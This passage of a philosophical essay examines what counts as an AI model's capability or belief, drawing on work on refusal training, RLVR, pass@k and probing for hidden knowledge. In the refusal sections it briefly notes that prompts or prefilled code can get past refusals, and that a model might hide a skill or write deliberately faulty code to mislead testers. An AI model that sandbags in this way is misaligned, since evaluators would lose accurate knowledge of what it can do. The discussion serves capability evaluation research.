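| Instruction to work in steps | 500 | 450 | 90% | 45% |
| Answer supplied | 0 | 0 | none to count | 100% |

The prompt that gives the answer away has the highest overall success rate, followed by the one with solved examples. But the instruction to work in steps does best if we count only the cases where the model tries to do the task. Harding and Sharadin expect differences of this kind. They suggest that solved examples help partly by getting a model to attempt the right task, whereas working in steps makes its attempts more successful. They also think that a fair comparison between two models should test each under the conditions that suit it best, even if the prompts differ.

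### Rare attempts and dangerous skills

If a model rarely attempts a task, discarding the outputs that are not attempts can leave too few to estimate its success rate well. Suppose that only 3 of 1,000 outputs count as attempts and that all 3 succeed. A model with a true success rate of 37% would succeed on all 3 about one time in twenty, so we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is at least 37%. If 300 attempts all succeeded, we could be 95% confident that it was at least 99%.

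Even many successful attempts don't show that a model has a general ability if it attempts only easy cases. A model that tries to multiply only when one of the numbers is 10,000,000 could have a perfect record without being able to multiply in general. Harding and Sharadin warn against crediting a model with an ability when it tries on only a narrow range of queries, and they recommend reporting how often it tries. That frequency is a propensity, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use the word, and predicting what users will see requires both it and the success rate.

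It is also unclear how often a model must succeed at a task to count as having the capability. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, point out that we credit the sprinter Usain Bolt with the ability to run 100 metres in record time, though he nearly always fails when he tries. A great artist may produce an innovative work only once or twice in a lifetime. We would require an assistant that plans meals to succeed far more often. The required success rate seems to depend on the task and on why we are asking.

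For harmful skills, the success rate required for a capability may be very low. Harding and Sharadin remark that we may be concerned if there is any situation in which a model produces hate speech, for example. If one in 50 of an assistant's attempts to write a break-in program works, the assistant is a poor programmer, but an attacker who can run 200 independent attempts has a 98% chance of getting at least one working program, and can find out which one works by running them. One success in 50 is far too many to be luck. We should not count every possible success as an ability, though, because then even a program that picks tokens at random would be dangerous.

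### How much help may a prompt give?

Harding and Sharadin think their condition rules out contrived prompts. It does rule out prompts that the model merely copies from, but prompts that contain instructions are harder to deal with. Suppose a prompt includes a ten-page manual on breaking into one kind of computer, and the assistant turns it into a working program. The program changes with the target and stays the same when the tester rewords the request, so the assistant is trying and succeeding. Because the definition doesn't limit how long a prompt may be or how hard it would be to find, it implies that the assistant has the ability to write such programs. But we could just as well say that the assistant can program from detailed instructions, and that the manual's author supplied the knowledge of how to break in.

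One could avoid this by naming the conditions in advance. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines a capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. Anyone can check such a claim, but changing the prompt then changes the capability itself, and the distinction between competence and performance disappears. Harding and Sharadin keep the general notion and add a narrower one for a model in a particular setting. For example, if users can change only the prompt, the tester holds everything else fixed. Even memorised answers can be enough for a capability in this narrower sense. If Kevin has already seen all of an auctioneer's vases, the auctioneer can rely on him to spot the forgeries, although he may be unable to judge a new vase.

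The philosopher Romy Jaster's proposal about human abilities suggests a compromise. As *Abilities* summarises it, someone can do something if they do it in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to. Applied to models, this would replace "some background conditions" with "enough of the relevant ones", so a single freak prompt would count for little. However, we would then have to decide which prompts are relevant, and someone guarding against attackers would include many that an ordinary user would never write.

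Whichever definition we choose, testers can measure how much a particular kind of help improves a model's performance. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, did this with 12 models that handle both images and text. A model that puts pictures in the wrong order may be unable to reason about time, or it may only have misjudged where the camera was. So the team divided each task into smaller questions. They compared a model's unaided score, which they call its natural capability, with its score when the prompt supplied correct answers to the earlier questions, which they call its intrinsic capability. On tasks that needed higher-level reasoning, the average score rose from 0.41 to 0.72, and the help removed 54% of the errors. On spatial tasks, the average rose only from 0.56 to 0.67.

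These results suggest that much of what looked like poor reasoning came from mistakes in earlier steps. They don't show that the models could have done the whole task unaided, because the prompt included correct intermediate answers. The intrinsic score measures a narrower capability, finishing the task from those answers. But when Hu and colleagues supplied wrong intermediate answers, 10 of the 12 models still did better on the reasoning tasks than with no help. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from seeing how the task breaks down rather than from the information itself.

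### Masks and finks

A mask stops a disposition from showing but leaves it in place, as packing does with a fragile glass. A fink changes the disposition itself at the moment of the test, like a device that makes a dead wire live when someone touches it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a "reverse-cycle" version, which cuts off a live wire just before someone touches it, so the wire is live now but wouldn't conduct if touched.

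David Lewis proposed a definition that deals with finks. In simplified form, a thing has a disposition if it has some internal property that would combine with the trigger to produce the display, provided the thing kept that property long enough. The live wire meets this definition because it would conduct if it kept its free electrons. But the definition doesn't deal so easily with masks, because the packed glass keeps its internal structure throughout the blow and still doesn't break.

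A content filter that deletes every harmful output is a fairly clear mask. Harding and Sharadin say that the model behind a perfect filter keeps its general ability but lacks the ability as deployed. On their view, the model and filter together lack it altogether. The model is like a trained tennis player with no racquet, miles from the nearest court.

A refusal would be a fink only if the request removed whatever the skill depends on. An ordinary chat model's weights don't change while it replies, so if the skill is in the weights when the request arrives, it is still there when the model declines. A scaffold could create a fink by passing every request about hacking to a smaller model that never learned the skill, because the whole system would then lose the ability whenever someone asked it to hack.

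Trained refusal is therefore more like a mask, but one inside the weights. Philosophers disagree about whether a thing can mask its own dispositions. *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* (Kittle 2015) sets out the dispute. Randolph Clarke recalls a childhood football game in which he broke free of the defenders, ran for the goal and dropped the ball. He argues that he was able to score, and that his own tendency to drop the ball masked this ability. Sungho Choi replies that by this reasoning a healthy bird is disposed to fall out of the sky, and only its ability to fly masks that disposition.

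Kittle suggests that we have to specify the circumstances in which each disposition operates and how often it must show itself. A boy might count as able to score if he scores on 30% of his runs, and as prone to drop the ball if he drops it on 20%, so he can be both. A bird that nearly always flies in ordinary air can't also be disposed to fall in ordinary air, though it may well be disposed to fall in a vacuum.

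On this account, the assistant isn't disposed to write a break-in program when someone plainly asks, because it refuses nearly every such request. It may still be disposed to write one when the request looks like a security exercise. If so, post-training removed one disposition and left the other, and we needn't suppose that either is masked. But neither disposition is quite the ability that Harding and Sharadin describe, which is to succeed *when trying*. A mask in the strict sense would let the assistant try but make it fail, whereas a refusal prevents the attempt.

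### When nothing gets the model to try

People can also be unable to try. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagines someone with a pathological aversion to red sweets, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. He would succeed in taking one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose it, so he seems unable to take one. Vetter and Jaster call such cases averted attempts and add the example of Betty, who is in a coma. Suppose the coma leaves intact every mechanism she would need to add 279 and 315 in her head, and only prevents the thoughts that would start them. In a good sense she still can't do the sum, and if so, an intact mechanism isn't enough for an ability.

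Most trained refusals seem to block an ability less completely than a coma does. Harding and Sharadin argue that training on human preferences usually changes how often a model tries to do harmful things, not how well it does them. They point out that this training alters the weights little compared with pretraining, that a modest amount of further training undoes it, and that suitable prompts get around it. The evidence they cite dates from 2023, so it can't settle how deep a current model's refusals go. In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière likewise argues that current methods reinforce "shallow behavioral dispositions", which attackers can overcome by setting a model's norms of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness against one another. If some prompt still gets the assistant to write working break-in programs, it has the ability to write them, even if it refuses every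 plain request.

Harding and Sharadin find it harder to judge a case where refusal training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could get the model to try. They think we would want to say that the training had removed the ability. But it might still be true that the model *would* succeed if it tried, and then their definition gives the wrong answer. They mention a repair by Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues, on which someone can do something if trying some practically available action would bring it about. *Abilities* objects that this leaves "practically available" unexplained, and it is hard to see why taking the sweet is available to most of us but not to Lehrer's man.

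Harding and Sharadin suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. This gives the right answer for the perfect refuser, because the probability is practically zero under every prompt. But it makes availability depend on how often the model does something, which the appeal to trying was meant to set aside. A skill that the model uses once in a million replies would be barely available. Their proposal works best if we look for the prompt that makes the action most likely, but then the worry about contrived prompts returns.

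Unlike Betty, a language model continues whatever text it receives, so someone running the assistant's weights on their own computer can write the first lines of the break-in program and let the model continue. If the rest of the program works, that person can produce break-in programs with the model's help, whether or not we say that the model can. Harding and Sharadin separate claims about what a model can do from claims about what a user can do with it, and the second kind often matters more for preventing misuse.

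A model's statements about its own abilities don't settle whether it has a capability. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) examines refusals in which a model says it is unable to do something, and concludes that they reflected policy rather than missing information. This is an interpretation of the model's behaviour, based on reading long conversations without access to the network's internal states. Still, "I can't" is weak evidence of inability when training may have taught the model to say it.

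A better test would compare the model before and after its refusal training. Suppose the earlier version attempts 90% of requests for break-in programs and succeeds in 40% of its attempts. If the later version attempts only 1% but still succeeds in about 40% of those, on requests of similar difficulty, the training has probably changed only its willingness. If it succeeds in only 5% of its attempts, the skill itself may be damaged. But a model could write a plausible program with a deliberate fault in it. The program would still change with the target and persist when the request was reworded, so the behavioural test would count it as an honest attempt. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the model had lost a skill it was holding back.

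## Does something that needs more reasoning or training to appear already count?

A model that fails a test may succeed after it reasons for longer, sees a few examples or receives further training. One might infer that the capability was in the model all along. Philosophers have debated the same inference about human beliefs, mostly those that people have never had a reason to think about.

### Believing something and being ready to believe it

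The philosopher William Lycan wrote in 1986 that his wife Mary had just compared his tie to a fairground prize. She plainly believed what she said. Lycan thought she also tacitly believed that she was less than eighteen feet tall. She had presumably never considered the question, but she would have said yes immediately if asked.

Robert Audi rejected this kind of conclusion in a 1994 paper, *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe*. The sleeper's belief about Paris is a dispositional belief, whereas a disposition to believe is only a readiness to form a belief once the question comes up. Audi accepted that an earlier belief is the most obvious explanation of a quick answer, but not that it is the best one. Mary knows roughly how tall she is, so she can form the belief about eighteen feet when asked.

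Paterson (2018), in *Doxastic Dispositions*, sides with Audi and shows that the alternative gives people endlessly many beliefs. If Mary believes that she is less than eighteen feet tall, she seems also to believe that she is less than nineteen feet tall, less than twenty, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) makes the same point about people who know that there are eight planets. They would also believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and fewer than any larger number, although nobody has stored all of these beliefs.

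Paterson argues that even if a belief is a disposition, Mary's being disposed to say yes doesn't mean she already has the belief. In his view, she is only disposed to *acquire* the relevant disposition. He compares her to glasses that darken in sunlight. Indoors, they are disposed to become dark, but they don't yet filter light as dark glasses do.

The comparison fits Mary less well than it fits the glasses. She already behaves like someone who believes she is less than eighteen feet tall, since she walks under high arches without ducking and would turn down an eighteen-foot dress. She doesn't need to consider her height first. But her belief about her actual height explains all of this behavior, so attributing a second belief to her adds nothing. For most of the endless consequences of what she believes, there is no behavior to explain.

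Many philosophers take a middle position, on which people hold some beliefs tacitly because they could easily derive them from others. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of the belief that Ronald McDonald was never president of the United States. Daniel Dennett suggested that such a belief must be *swiftly* derivable, but swiftness is a matter of degree, so this sets no sharp boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a view on which beliefs resemble maps more than lists of sentences. One map of the solar system shows that there are fewer than nine planets and fewer than ten, with no need to store or derive each fact separately.

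### Does believing *p* bring endless other beliefs?

Chalmers runs into the same problem with thought logging, his proposal to list an AI system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as it runs. If believing *p* means also believing "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, as he thinks it arguably does, a complete log would never end. An assistant that believes Alan Stevenson built the Skerryvore lighthouse would also believe that either Stevenson built it or the moon is made of cheese.

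He suggests shortening the log by including only occurrent attitudes (such as judgments the system is actively making), only the most significant attitudes on some scale, or only attitudes that meet a chosen criterion. Any of these would make a log usable by limiting what it records, but none determines which of the omitted items the system believes. Restricting the log to occurrent attitudes leaves out all standing beliefs.

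Some readers of Chalmers's paper objected that believing *p* and believing something that implies *p* are different states. Suppose one network has "*p* or *q*" stored in its weights and looks it up directly, while another looks up *p* and then applies general machinery for simple logic. Both answer "yes" when asked whether "*p* or *q*" is true, so logs of their answers would look the same. But if researchers edit the weights to replace *p* with something false, as they did with the location of the Eiffel Tower, the network that derives its answer will probably stop answering "yes", while the network that stored the sentence may continue to. Predicting what these networks will do therefore requires knowing which one stores the sentence and which one derives it.

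One could repair the definition by saying that a system believes only what it can bring to mind with less than a set amount of computation. For a language model, this might be measured by the number of tokens it writes before it answers. The list of beliefs would then be finite but still long. If *q* can be any string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰ possible strings. Most are nonsense, but the rest would still be too many to log. The limit would also be arbitrary. It seems more informative to report what a system stores, what it would derive, and how much computation the derivation takes.

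### Speaking French and being able to learn it

Abilities allow a similar distinction. A woman who speaks no French, but would speak it after two years of lessons, is able to learn French but not to speak it. We rarely confuse the two in people, because learning a language takes so much longer than using it. With a language model, a few lines of extra text can produce a behavior in a second that was absent without them, so it is harder to say whether the model has used an ability or acquired one.

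Immediate recall is the clearest case. When a user asks who built Skerryvore, the assistant answers "Alan Stevenson" without working anything out first. If that answer also passes the tests of use and endorsement, there is no reason to call it a mere readiness to believe.

Reasoning before answering can help an assistant retrieve a stored fact or work out a new one. Asked which lighthouse Stevenson completed in 1844, the assistant might write out what it knows about his family, mention Skerryvore and correct its first answer. The fact was already stored, and the reasoning supplied a cue, much as people run through the alphabet to recall a name. Experiments have found that reasoning does improve the recall of facts. By contrast, the product of two eight-digit numbers has probably never appeared in the training text. The assistant has no belief about it until it calculates it, only at most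 a disposition to believe.

If the assistant reliably gets multiplication problems right by working through them, it could already multiply before it started. A child who needs pencil and paper for long multiplication can still multiply, because writing out the steps is how people do it. The same working can therefore exercise a standing ability and create a new belief about the answer. So needing time to reason is a much better argument against a standing belief than against a standing ability.

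Suppose a user writes twenty sentences in English, each with a translation into a language she has invented, and the assistant correctly translates a twenty-first. The weights haven't changed, and in the next conversation the skill is gone. We should say that the assistant has a standing ability to learn from examples, and that the model together with this prompt can translate. Like Paterson's glasses, the assistant loses the new disposition when the conditions that produced it end. Harding and Sharadin instead treat the prompt as part of the background conditions, so their definition implies that the assistant could translate into this language before the user had invented it, which is hard to accept.

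If the twenty translations are into French, they may only have shown the assistant what the user wanted, without teaching it any French. They can't contain most of the words needed for other sentences, so if the assistant translates those words correctly, it must have learned them in training. A tester can tell whether the ability came from training or the examples by choosing new sentences whose vocabulary and grammar don't occur in the examples.

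Training changes a system more than extra reasoning does, because it alters the weights and so produces a different network. To conclude that the original network already had the skill, we need evidence that the training revealed the skill rather than created it.

### When does training reveal a skill?

Suppose someone trains the assistant further and it begins to write working break-in programs. If it needed only ten examples, while a similar model that has never seen such code needs ten thousand, the ten examples can't have supplied everything the assistant needed. It may already have had the skill, or it may only have had related knowledge that made the skill faster to learn. A Spanish speaker can learn Italian much faster than someone who speaks only Japanese, even if she spoke no Italian before her first lesson. Researchers have also trained models to hide a skill deliberately, which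 lets them study cases where they know the skill is present.

Training on unrelated examples gives better evidence that a capability was already stored. If the assistant starts to write programs that break into computers after training on friendly answers to cooking questions, those answers can't have taught it how. The training has presumably weakened its refusals. If the training has no effect, we learn little, because the refusals may have survived.

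We can also ask whether the untrained model ever succeeds when it gets many attempts. Researchers measure this with a score called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%. If training then raises pass@1 to 50%, the model solves more often a problem it already sometimes solved. Failures are harder to interpret, because after 256 in a row we can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 1.2%. Refusals don't count as failures here, because they aren't attempts.

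### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

Much of the recent evidence concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program checks each one, for instance by comparing it with the known solution. Training then adjusts the weights to make right answers more likely and wrong answers less likely. Models trained this way do much better at mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether they have gained new abilities.

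Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models matched and then surpassed them. On the Minerva mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts.

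The original models might have been guessing, since a wrong argument can end in the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved in a set of school mathematics questions. The original model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was sound throughout. The results were similar in programming, where guessing is unlikely to work because an answer has to pass a series of tests.

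Yue and colleagues also tried distillation, which trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger one. The distilled model beat the original at every number of attempts, which shows that pass@*k* can detect an expansion when training produces one. They conclude that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, whereas current RLVR mostly increases how often a model finds solutions it could already find.

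*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this on a smaller scale. It examines 29 school mathematics problems that a model with 1.5 billion weights got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. The earlier, wrong answers came from always choosing the most likely token. When the researchers sampled tokens at random instead, the original model solved these problems in 23.5% of single attempts and solved all 29 within 64 attempts, so the training fixed problems the model could already sometimes solve. In these experiments, short training mostly changed how the model formatted its answers, but longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

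### What a falling score can hide

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute the inference from a falling pass@256 to the absence of new abilities. In a typical training run, the model tries each problem eight times. If even one attempt in eight succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is already

$$1-(7/8)^{256} \approx 1.$$

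Further training on that problem can't raise this score, but it can make the model favour a narrower range of solutions, which lowers the score on other problems. These losses may outnumber real gains elsewhere and hide them.

In Chen and colleagues' own training run, the later stages added little. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They also followed the problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model began to solve some of these early in training, but it stopped solving a larger number of other problems.

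Some of these problems may appear newly solvable only by chance. Suppose the original model solves a problem in 0.2% of attempts. It has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256, even without any training in between. A second set of samples from the original model would show how many problems appear newly solvable for this reason.

An experiment that restricted the training is less open to this worry. Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests. Since every attempt was wrong, the updates never included a right answer and could only make wrong ones less likely. The solutions that appeared afterwards must have come from tendencies the network already had, or from how the corrections generalised. The model can now solve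 more problems within 256 attempts, but this doesn't look much like learning a solution from scratch.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports the most striking result on the other side, using a family of artificial puzzles designed to require unfamiliar strategies. A model with 4 billion weights solved none of them in 128 attempts, and after reinforcement learning in stages it solved 100%. Failing 128 times on one puzzle would be compatible with a success rate of about 2%, but failing 128 times on each of 100 similar puzzles would put the average rate below one in 4,000. If the original model could solve these puzzles at all, it would succeed too rarely for any user to notice.

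Studies of the networks' internal activity haven't settled the matter either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training and active by the end, and presents them as direct evidence of new abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed which answers a model produced but did not reshape its internal representations of arithmetic errors. These findings are compatible because a network could keep its old representations of errors while forming new features for something else. A new feature could also be a new combination of old ones.

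### More frequent, or new?

The two sides may disagree more about what an ability is than about what happened. Yue and colleagues count a model as able to solve a problem if any of its attempts succeeds. They recognise that even random tokens would pass this test with enough attempts, so they insist on realistic numbers such as 128 or 1,024. On Harding and Sharadin's account, an ability also requires reliable success, which a model that is right once in 200 attempts doesn't achieve. If someone can check the answers, as with a program that either runs or doesn't, the model and the checker together can solve the problem, but a user with 200 different answers to a mathematics problem and no way to check them has gained very little.

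So RLVR could give a model an ability that it lacked, even if the original model would eventually have found every solution the trained model now produces. Training would have made the model reliable at something it rarely did before. If the skill is dangerous, though, the original model may already count as having it, because even rare success can be enough for an attacker.

Much of the remaining disagreement concerns combinations of skills. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes one camp that thinks RLVR amplifies existing competence and another that thinks it can build new, complex abilities from simpler ones. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), experiments suggest that models can learn to combine skills from pretraining, but it is unclear how far they can learn completely new ones. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement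 Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that the effect of training depends on the task. Training makes success more frequent on tasks where the original model already succeeds, and may unlock new behaviour on tasks near the edge of its ability. Most of the experiments used models with 32 billion weights or fewer, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change their result.

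A simple calculation shows why the edge matters. Suppose that a problem takes 50 steps, that every step has to be right, and that training raises the success rate on each step from 90% to 99%. (The numbers are invented, and the steps are independent.)

| Steps in the problem | Original model, one attempt | Original model, 256 attempts | Trained model, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 73% | 61% |
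| 100 | 0.003% | 0.7% | 37% |

On the 50-step problems, the original model usually succeeds at least once in 256 attempts, so the training seems only to have made it use an existing ability more often. On the 100-step problems it almost never succeeds, so the training seems to have created a new ability. But the change in the network is the same in both cases. The original model could already take each step fairly reliably, but it couldn't solve the longer problems, just as someone may know a good deal of French vocabulary and grammar without being able to hold a conversation.

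## Does a model believe the facts that it stores but does not state?

Models often fail to state a fact they have stored when someone asks for it, even though stating a single fact involves no chain of steps that could go wrong. Researchers have measured how much models leave unstated, partly by reading their activations and partly by asking about the same fact in several ways. Whether a model believes these unstated facts also depends on what counts as a belief.

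### A stored item or a pattern of behaviour

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, argues that to believe something is to match, closely enough, the pattern of dispositions that we associate with that belief. Someone who believes that there is beer in her fridge tends to say so, look there when she wants a beer, offer one to a thirsty guest, and infer that there is beer in the house. She can lack some of these dispositions and still have the belief, and no single one is enough. Schwitzgebel notes that most philosophers of mind instead take believing something to mean having a representation of it in the mind. He objects that a representation seems to be either there or not, whereas people often partly believe things.

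Schwitzgebel's pattern also includes conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised when the fridge turns out to be empty. The thin sense of "belief" used here leaves these out, so a language model's pattern consists of what the model would say, do and infer.

Some departures from the pattern don't count against a belief. Joe may deny that he has any beer because he is stingy with it, but he still believes it is there. Similarly, if a developer tells an assistant to keep a customer's address secret, the assistant's silence is no evidence that it lacks a belief about the address. A wrong answer to a plain question does count against the belief, provided that the model was trying to answer.

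Schwitzgebel describes slowly forgetting the telephone number of his old apartment in Berkeley. At first he could recall it easily. Later it took effort, and sometimes he couldn't recall it at all. By the time he wrote the paper, he needed a prompt, and he expected that he would eventually only be able to pick the number out from a list, and in the end not even that. His confidence didn't fade smoothly, since with one prompt he might be certain of the number and with another have no idea. On Schwitzgebel's view, he was gradually losing the belief itself, and once we have described what he could recall and when, there is no further question about whether he *really* believed it. Someone who thinks of beliefs as stored items would probably say instead that the number stayed in his memory and became harder to retrieve.

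As Friedman and Duede describe the storage view, a belief must be able to affect what the system does and must play a certain role in how it works. So on both views, a stored fact that has no effect at all is not a belief. The views differ on stored facts that have some effect, but less than we would expect.

### Right answers that a model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models store more facts than they express. They measure knowledge by how well a model ranks possible answers. Take a question *q*, a set *A* of right answers (including different ways of writing the same one) and a set *W* of plausible wrong answers. A scoring method *S* gives each answer a number, and the degree of knowledge is the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

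$$K_q = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W} \mathbf{1}[S(q,a) > S(q,w)].$$

The full definition averages this over all wordings of the question, though the experiment used one wording for each.

An external scoring method uses only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. It might use the probability that the model produces an answer, or the probability that the model calls the answer correct when shown it. An internal method may also use the model's activations. Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier, to tell right answers from wrong ones by the activations they cause. A model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal method ranks the answers better than every external one.

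One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. These are the scores for Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion weights:

| Candidate answer | Probability of producing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
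| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The experiment covered three models with 7 to 9 billion weights and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are hard to guess, unlike capital cities. For each question, the team sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model grade them, and added the right answer if it hadn't come up. The probe beat every external method for all three models and all four kinds of question. It beat the best external method by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2. These are relative differences, so a rise in *K* from 0.50 to 0.70 would be a 40% advantage.

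In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Also requiring that the model give the right answer a probability below 1% reduced this to 7.2%. After 1,000 failures, we can be 95% confident that the model gives the right answer less than 0.3% of the time under that prompt. The prompt asked for the right answer and gave no reason to withhold it, so Joe's excuse does not apply to these failures.

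Gekhman and colleagues call such cases perfect knowledge, but only the probe's ranking of the answers is perfect. It ranked "Volvo Buses" first with a score of just 0.465, so if each answer were judged separately, all six would be rated more likely wrong than right. The model itself did worse than Schwitzgebel would have done at the stage when he could only pick his old number out of a list. When shown the candidates one at a time, it was as likely to accept "BMW Group" as "Volvo Buses".

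### Does a probe find knowledge or add its own?

The rings in a tree trunk record past droughts, and a botanist can learn to read them, but we don't conclude that the tree believes there was a drought. When we use a probe on a model, we have to ask both whether the information comes from the model and whether the model itself can use it.

The individual facts in the Gekhman experiment can't have come from the probe. The team trained it on 2,000 questions, removed those that overlapped with the test, and found that 1,000 worked nearly as well. A simple classifier could not have learned from that training who makes a particular bus.

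They also chose the probe's training answers carefully. If most of the right answers come from questions the model can answer and most of the wrong ones from questions it can't, a probe may learn to detect whether the model can answer the question, which doesn't help it choose between two answers. So they trained mainly on questions that the model got right, pairing its usual answer with a wrong one sampled at a more random setting. The right answers in this training were generally the ones the model was more likely to give, so a probe that had learned only to detect likely answers would have ranked the never-produced answers low. The probe ranked some of them first, so it must have learned something else.

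That need not have been the fact in question. Both right answers about the B58 repeat the word "Volvo" from the question, and none of the wrong ones do. A rule that favoured answers sharing a word with the question would have put all eight pairs in the right order without any information about buses. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) suggests the problem is general. In the usual kind of experiment, where a model generates the answers, a simple classifier using ten surface features of the answers matched or beat probes on data unlike its training data.

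The same paper reports a more controlled test, in which the model had to judge whether answers were valid. The model's preference for "yes" over "no" scored between 0.887 and 0.980 at ranking valid answers above invalid ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe added 0.076 to the score for a model with 0.6 billion weights, but only 0.008 for one with 8 billion. Most of the errors came from the threshold for how strong the preference had to be before the model said yes, and changing that number closed the gap.

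A badly placed threshold would explain why Gemma 2 called both Volvo and BMW correct, but not the 40% average gap, because that gap is based on rankings, which don't depend on the threshold. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) concludes that hidden states mostly don't contain more knowledge than the model expresses, so the size of the gap is in dispute. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test larger models because sampling and marking so many answers is expensive.

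A probe that predicts whether a model will get a question right may have learned only that some questions, such as those about obscure record labels, are hard, which any model could detect. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) therefore separates public information, which is in the question itself, from private signals, such as whether this particular model has retrieved the fact. One way to tell them apart is to train a second probe on a different model's activations as it reads the same questions. If the second probe predicts the first model's mistakes equally well, the first probe gives no evidence of private knowledge. This problem matters less for the Gekhman experiment because it compares answers to the *same* question, so an easy question raises the scores of right and wrong answers alike.

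Even information that is present in the network may not influence the answer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that used activations from the twelfth layer of a Llama 3 model to separate true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. In later layers the information was lost, or at least no longer easy to separate. The paper infers that a model which answers wrongly may still have determined the truth earlier. But this result doesn't show that any later part of the network used the information, so "determined" is too strong.

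*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to find the right option and another to find the option the model would choose. The first probe was right more often than the model, and the second was often more than 90% accurate. So the model's activations can contain information about both the right answer and the wrong one it is about to give.

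The probe can also become part of a larger system. When Gekhman and colleagues used it to select the best of 1,000 sampled answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. When they added correct answers that the sampling had missed, accuracy rose to 32.0%. A product built this way would state some facts that the model alone does not, and those answers would be evidence about what the combined system believes.

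### Four standards for beliefs inside a network

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose a way to tell when something inside a network counts as a belief. We can find out whether a person thinks rain is likelier than snow by letting her choose which of the two would win her a dollar. A language model can't collect the dollar and may not care about it, but we can inspect and alter every number inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, meaning a way the network marks claims as true or false and uses those marks to generate text. They were writing about plain chatbots, and agents that act through tools now supply more behaviour to study, but looking inside is still useful.

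Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards, which a network can meet to different degrees. The first is accuracy. On subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, the marks should mostly be right, because otherwise they wouldn't help to explain why the model does so well. High accuracy on simple facts isn't enough, however. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes that were more than 80% accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, which showed that the probes weren't detecting truth.

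The second standard is coherence. A model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, give the same verdict when the sentence is reworded, and handle combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Testers can check this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a model shouldn't mark both answers as true. Coherence doesn't identify truth either, because verdicts that track what most Westerners believe may be about as consistent across sentences as verdicts that track what is true.

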